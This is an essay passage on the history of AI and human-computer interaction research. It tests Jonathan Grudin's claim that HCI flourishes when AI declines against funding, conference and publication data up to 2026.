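Membership of a special interest group costs little, and many of SIGART's new members were probably curious outsiders. Haigh calls his analysis a first step, and it does not contradict Grudin on funding, since ARPA did end its speech programme. It does undermine the claim that HCI gained because AI was losing people and attention. If interest in AI nearly tripled while the HCI laboratories were forming, the two fields were growing at the same time, and HCI did not need people or attention that AI had lost.

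### The boom of the 1980s

Funding for AI returned after October 1981, when Japan presented its plans for a new generation of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The following year, the Japanese government set up an institute to run the ten-year Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build intelligent machines programmed in the logic-based language Prolog. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford led a campaign to present the project as an economic threat. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, Feigenbaum warned that without massive public investment in expert systems, the United States would lose its lead in computing to Japan, as it had in televisions and motorcycles.

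Congress relaxed antitrust law so that companies could found MCC together, and DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. The researchers promised a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system for managing battles. According to Grudin, attendance at the annual conference of AAAI, the main American AI society, reached 4,000 to 5,000 between 1986 and 1988. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*, a contemporary report, counted about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors in 1986.

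HCI did well during these years, although Grudin's argument implies that it should have languished. SIGCHI formed in 1982, and its first conference attracted more than 1,000 people the following year. The journal *Human-Computer Interaction* began in 1985. The Macintosh then brought computer scientists into CHI, which had consisted mostly of psychologists and human factors engineers. By Grudin's own account, CHI became an established part of computer science at this time.

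Grudin replies that AI still dominated funding and media attention. HCI might have grown even faster without it, but that is hard to test, especially since he gives a series of attendance figures for AAAI and no comparable series for CHI. His one good example of displacement is the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*, a leading outlet for HCI research. After 1985 it turned so far toward AI that it spun off a separate journal on knowledge acquisition in 1989, which it took back in 1996, well into the next AI winter. Journal pages are limited, and AI seems to have taken some that HCI might have had.

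At MCC, however, money from the AI boom paid HCI researchers' salaries. MCC turned down some HCI projects, but it also hired many HCI researchers, including Grudin, to work on projects that involved AI.

### The downturn of the 1990s

By the end of the decade DARPA had spent about $2 billion and had none of the three systems researchers had promised. It cut its AI funding sharply. AAAI attendance fell below 3,000 in 1990 and below 2,000 in 1991, then declined gradually to just under 1,000 in 2009.

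These figures exaggerate the field's decline over the longer period, because AI researchers had scattered across separate conferences. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences reached its low around 1999 and had fully recovered by the early 2010s, when it was spread over about a dozen meetings on subjects such as robots and neural networks. He still agrees that this winter was real. Companies stopped buying expert systems, and research grants became harder to get.

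DARPA redirected its computing research toward high-performance numerical computing, according to a history of the Strategic Computing Initiative that Haigh cites, so the money it saved did not go to HCI. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, moved money in the opposite direction from the one Grudin's claim predicts. AI researchers who had lost DARPA's support needed a new sponsor, and the NSF redirected much of its Human Interaction Program budget to AI topics. One programme manager told Grudin that his proudest accomplishment was doubling the already large budget for natural language understanding. Researchers on multiagent systems, in which several programs work together, also persuaded a friendly manager to give them a significant part of the budget for collaboration systems.

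This is the clearest transfer of money in Grudin's history, and it went from HCI to AI during an AI winter. It supports his view that the fields competed, but not his view that HCI gained when AI declined. When a large field loses its main sponsor, its many tenured professors remain and look for other grants, and the budget of a smaller, related field is an obvious source.

Grudin's case is stronger for the universities. Many computer science departments added HCI to their core courses in the 1990s and hired HCI faculty, and the number of HCI graduate students rose as the number in AI fell. A department could fill a vacancy in only one field, and a student could write only one dissertation, so HCI may well have taken some posts and students that would otherwise have gone to AI. But Grudin gives no counts, and Haigh found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established AI professors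 left in large numbers. AI and HCI were both becoming a normal part of a growing discipline, and the model curriculum that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society published in 1991 gave each nine lecture hours.

Cheaper hardware explains more of this period than competition does. *Information Science and Human-Computer Interaction*, another of Grudin's histories, notes that widely available computers did not have enough memory and processing power to spare for graphical interfaces until the mid-1980s. This improvement transformed CHI but ruined the companies that sold LISP machines, expensive workstations built to run AI researchers' preferred programming language. The machines became what Grudin calls "very expensive doorstops" because, by the late 1980s, LISP ran nearly as well on cheaper computers, notably the Macintosh, which also helped CHI.

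The AI winter that Grudin considers good for HCI also ended some of the work that connected the two fields. MCC closed its large AI-oriented HCI programme in the 1990s, which was one reason fewer AI papers appeared at CHI. New joint research came from people who no longer needed special machines, such as the groups at MIT and Minnesota that built recommender systems, programs that suggest films or articles based on other people's preferences. These groups published in both fields and used UNIX workstations and personal computers, whose prices were falling steadily.

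## Whether the fields came together by 2026

In 2009 Grudin expected four developments to bring AI and HCI together. Cheaper hardware would put AI on the ordinary machines that CHI researchers studied, and AI researchers would keep to more modest aims. AI products that worked would need good interfaces, and researchers in each field would learn the other's skills. He relied most on the falling cost of hardware, which, he wrote, "all but guarantees that AI will continue to move into the CHI mainstream".

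AI did move into the CHI mainstream, in large part because access was cheap. Grudin had expected people to run AI on standard PCs or to reach it on servers through a browser, and the servers turned out to matter more. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, HCI researchers could build on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more) by sending requests to OpenAI's servers, without needing a special workstation. But the models became very expensive to build, so researchers in the two fields now often use the same model but don't have the same power to change it.

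### Who pays for AI

The contrast between government-funded AI and industry-funded CHI had largely disappeared by 2026. *Rethinking HCI Education for the Era of AI* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2026) cites a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed and colleagues, *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, on the growth of industry funding for AI. The sums have grown since then. Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Bond sales are a crude guide to research spending, but the sum is far more than DARPA spent on AI in the entire 1980s.

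Companies meanwhile became less prominent among the leading publishers of "disruptive" HCI papers, which later researchers tend to cite without also citing the earlier work behind them. *The Sharply Decreasing Disruptiveness of HCI* (Chen and Li, 2025) ranked institutions by how many such papers they published. Companies held five of the top ten places in 1991–2000, one in 2016–2020 (Microsoft) and none in 2021–2023. Xerox PARC, which led the list until 2000, had dropped out of the top ten by 2011. The ranking covers authorship rather than funding, so it does not prove that companies stopped paying for HCI research.

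An AI company with paying customers has a reason to care about usability that an ARPA contractor lacked. This fits Grudin's explanation, although such a company may hire its own designers without using any research from CHI.

### Software as a partner

Grudin changed his view of computers seven years after the *AI Magazine* article. In *Human-Computer Integration*, the cover story of *Interactions* for November–December 2016, he and Umer Farooq of Microsoft argued that the era of human-computer interaction was giving way to an era of integration. For decades, computers had carried out a command and then waited for the next one. By 2016, software was also working between commands, often without being told to, and Farooq and Grudin thought designers should treat it as a partner.

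They used dinner to explain the difference between interaction and integration. If you hire a cook and specify the week's menu, you are only interacting with the cook. If your husband is cooking and you want burgers, he might notice that the ingredients for a stir-fry are about to go off, suggest that instead, and get you to chop the vegetables. Each of you knows something the other doesn't, and you decide on the meal together. Their software example was TurboTax, an American tax-filing program that interviews users but lets them skip straight to the forms. They described a continuum from interaction to integration, and said that a product with awkward basic interaction would make a bad partner.

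The change of view also affected how Farooq and Grudin thought software should be tested. A usability test can show whether someone can complete a tax return with a program. They wanted researchers to add longer studies in everyday settings to find out whether the program makes people feel safe and comfortable.

This departs considerably from Grudin's position in 2009, when he answered Negroponte's safety argument by saying that computers are not dangerous while people who understand the context control them. In the 2016 article, an imaginary commuter, Arya, reads a newspaper while her car drives itself. When sunlight obscures the lane markings on the wet road, the car signals her to take over. She is supposed to understand the context, but she has been reading. Farooq and Grudin suggest that the car could watch her eyelids for signs of fatigue, which might help but would make her safety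 depend on how well the car understands her.

They did see two risks. People may assume that software which seems considerate in one situation will be considerate in others, and the software may serve a goal that conflicts with the user's, as when a website tries to hold the attention of someone who wants to leave. Most of their examples were mild, such as an alarm that goes off early in bad weather, and the word "partner" suits later systems better. Hornbæk and colleagues start from the fact that AI can now respond unpredictably and act autonomously.

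AI products have also given HCI researchers plenty to study, as Grudin expected. Chatbots have made ordinary language a common way to use a computer, as AI researchers promised in the 1980s, but it has its own interface problems. Hornbæk and colleagues describe a study by J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues of why people struggle to write instructions for language models. The study traced the trouble to expectations people carry over from talking to each other. A group led by Hari Subramonyam extended a theory by Don Norman, Grudin's old adviser, to describe a "gulf of envisioning," in which users cannot easily tell which of their intentions a model can carry out.

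It is unclear whether good interfaces decided which products succeeded. Hornbæk and colleagues list several products with AI features that seemed well grounded in HCI but failed in the market, including Apple's Vision Pro headset and the AI Pin, a wearable assistant.

### Language models in CHI papers

Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI*, measured how far language models had spread through the conference. They searched the titles and abstracts of 4,077 full papers from 2020 to 2024 for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "Claude", and found 152 papers. To check what the search had missed, one author read 200 of the remaining papers and found one more. At that rate, the search would have missed about twenty papers, which would hardly change the trend.

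Language models featured in 2 of 758 papers in 2020, 22 of 879 in 2023 and 115 of 1,057 (about 11%) in 2024. Pang and colleagues left out general terms such as "artificial intelligence" and older language models that do not generate text, so AI as a whole had a larger share.

Of the 153 papers, 151 made an empirical contribution, often about how people viewed or used the models, and 94 presented something the researchers had built. Writing and communication was the most common subject (35 papers), followed by tools that extend what people can do (26) and education (22). Some researchers built a model into a prototype, and others used one to analyse their data or in place of human participants.

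HCI researchers have taken up AI techniques, much as Grudin forecast. *The Global Impact of Generative AI on the HCI Landscape* (Freeman, Lampe and colleagues, 2026) describes a boom in AI-related research at CHI from both universities and companies. Teaching has been slower to change. Hornbæk and colleagues complain that HCI courses still rely on ideas of interaction from the desktop era, and Kristensson, Churchill and colleagues organised a meeting at CHI 2026 to discuss what to teach instead (*The Role of AI in HCI Education*, 2026).

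There is much less evidence that AI researchers have learned HCI. In an analysis cited by Pang and colleagues, Movva and colleagues found that HCI and the models' effects on society were the two fastest-growing topics among 16,979 papers on language models from 2018 to 2023. But researchers can write about users without training in how to study them. A count of people who publish in both fields would be better evidence, since in 2006 Grudin used the scarcity of such people to show how far apart the fields were.

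More AI papers at CHI could also mean that AI is absorbing HCI. In a CHI 2026 panel, *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026) said that HCI, like many other disciplines, "is facing a crisis" over how, when and for what to use AI. Nearly nine in ten papers in 2024 had nothing about language models in the title or abstract, so the figures up to that year do not show absorption. They do suggest that some HCI research depends on models built by companies. The "Usable AI" issue had called for designers to look for the algorithm and the interface together, but a researcher who builds on a company's closed model has to accept the algorithm as it is.

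Some of the work comes close to what the editors wanted. Sixteen of the 153 papers dealt with making language models more reliable or checking whether their output was valid. One of them presented AI Chain, a visual tool for working with language models, which improved the results and made the system easier to understand and control. Overall, though, HCI researchers seem to have moved toward AI much more than AI researchers have toward HCI.

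### The claim of an HCI winter

Hornbæk and colleagues see the spread of language models through CHI as a bad sign. Their article appeared in January 2026 in *Interactions*, the magazine that had published "Turing Maturing", and it begins with Grudin's claim that HCI suffers when AI flourishes. They believe many readers will agree that HCI "has been enduring a winter". Their evidence is the declining impact of HCI articles, "rampant LLM-ification", frustrated users, failed products and the explosive growth of AI.

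Their remedy is better teaching, in which students learn how AI changes interaction, which principles will outlast the current technology, how to back up a design with evidence, and how to combine science, design and engineering. The three had recently published an HCI textbook, so they had a stake in whether the field needed new teaching material.

They cite Chen and Li for the declining impact, but Chen and Li measured how disruptive papers were. Chen and Li scored 17,476 papers published at CHI and three other HCI conferences between 1982 and 2023, using the citation index that Kim and colleagues applied to patents. A paper counts as disruptive if its score is above zero. Chen and Li say that disruptiveness is very different from academic impact, and the correlation between a paper's score and its citation count was only 0.020.

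The decline is real on their measure, but most of it came too early for language models to have caused it.

| CHI conference | Papers with a score | Disruptive papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 59 | 48 | 81% |
| 2000 | 72 | 52 | 72% |
| 2010 | 300 | 132 | 44% |
| 2020 | 752 | 142 | 19% |
| 2023 | 531 | 107 | 20% |

The steepest fall came between 2000 and 2010, when attendance at the main American AI conference was still declining. That decade should have been a good one for HCI if HCI did well whenever AI did badly. The number of disruptive papers rose until 2020, but the total number of papers rose much faster. Chen and Li also point out that reference lists have grown, which lowers the score because a later author is more likely to cite at least one work on a longer list.

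Other fields show a similar decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) lists over 100 studies of the question, and most found a decline. But Chen and Li found a steeper drop in HCI than in science as a whole, so HCI may have a problem of its own, though it began long before the current AI boom.

Grudin uses "winter" to mean a loss of funding and interest. Hornbæk and colleagues give no figures for HCI grants, jobs or students, but interest in CHI appears to be higher than ever. *Papers Chairs' Welcome* (Bozzon, Kosch and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,730 submissions for 2026, two-thirds more than the 4,046 in 2024, and a record 1,702 accepted papers. In 2009, Grudin worried that conference submissions in both fields were levelling off.

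The number of submissions is a less reliable sign of interest than it used to be, because AI makes papers quicker to write. In *What Happens When CHI Reaches 30,000 Submissions in 2030?*, Schoning (2026) warned of a "tsunami" of AI-accelerated papers. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch (one of the 2026 paper chairs), Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 CHI papers and found that words typical of AI-written prose peaked around 2024 and then faded. The prose had also become denser and harder to read, but this started before authors could have used language models, and the researchers concluded that AI sped it up. The study examined style, so it cannot show how many of the extra submissions are due to AI.

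Acceptance rates at CHI also vary by subcommittee. Mayer and Freeman (2026) report in *Insights into the Papers Track Post-PC Meeting Outcomes* that the subcommittee on computational interaction, a natural place to send technical AI work, accepted 15.8% of submissions, the lowest rate of the eighteen. The subcommittee on critical computing had the highest, 33.6%. Computational interaction may have received more weak or unsuitable papers, rather than being resistant to AI, since it also had the highest share of papers that the organisers rejected without full review.

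Hornbæk and colleagues expect HCI to flourish again when AI development stagnates and attention shifts from models to applications. AI had not stagnated by the end of 2026, and a slump might not help HCI much now. When MCC closed its AI-oriented HCI programme in the 1990s, HCI researchers lost out too, and many more of them depend on AI companies' models today.

### Ambition and ability

Grudin was most clearly wrong about AI's aims. He thought AI researchers had scaled down their ambitions, and he cited a 2009 study by AAAI, the American AI society, which found almost unanimous agreement that ultraintelligence was not near. In 2016 he and Farooq wrote that the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass people, "has receded ever further into the future".

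AI companies now publish figures on how much of people's paid work their systems can do. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI systems complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best system scored 2.5%.

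Grudin's 2009 remark that "machines can't do what we do" was fair at the time but has become harder to defend. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

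Someone who shared Grudin's view of intelligence could accept this proof and keep some of his doubts, because a proof that a computer can check is unambiguous. The freelance projects are a harder test of his view, because clients seldom spell out everything they want. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of a professional on nearly six projects in ten, so Grudin's remark holds for much of this work. However, the best score had risen sixteenfold in about a year.

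Despite these results, the early forecasts were wrong. Simon expected machines to be able to do any work a man can do by 1980, and in 2026 they still could not. But a missed date mainly shows that the forecaster misjudged how hard the problem was, and is much weaker evidence that nobody can build the machine. Sceptics have been wrong too. In the notes to his article, Grudin points out that Hubert Dreyfus, who had exposed exaggerated AI predictions in 1972, also dismissed the prospects of computer chess, and so did no better than Newell and Simon, who predicted a computer champion far too early. The dates that Kurzweil and Moravec gave in 1999, about 2029 to 2039, have not arrived yet.

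Grudin's account of the separation depends only on the mistake about dates, not on whether such machines were possible.
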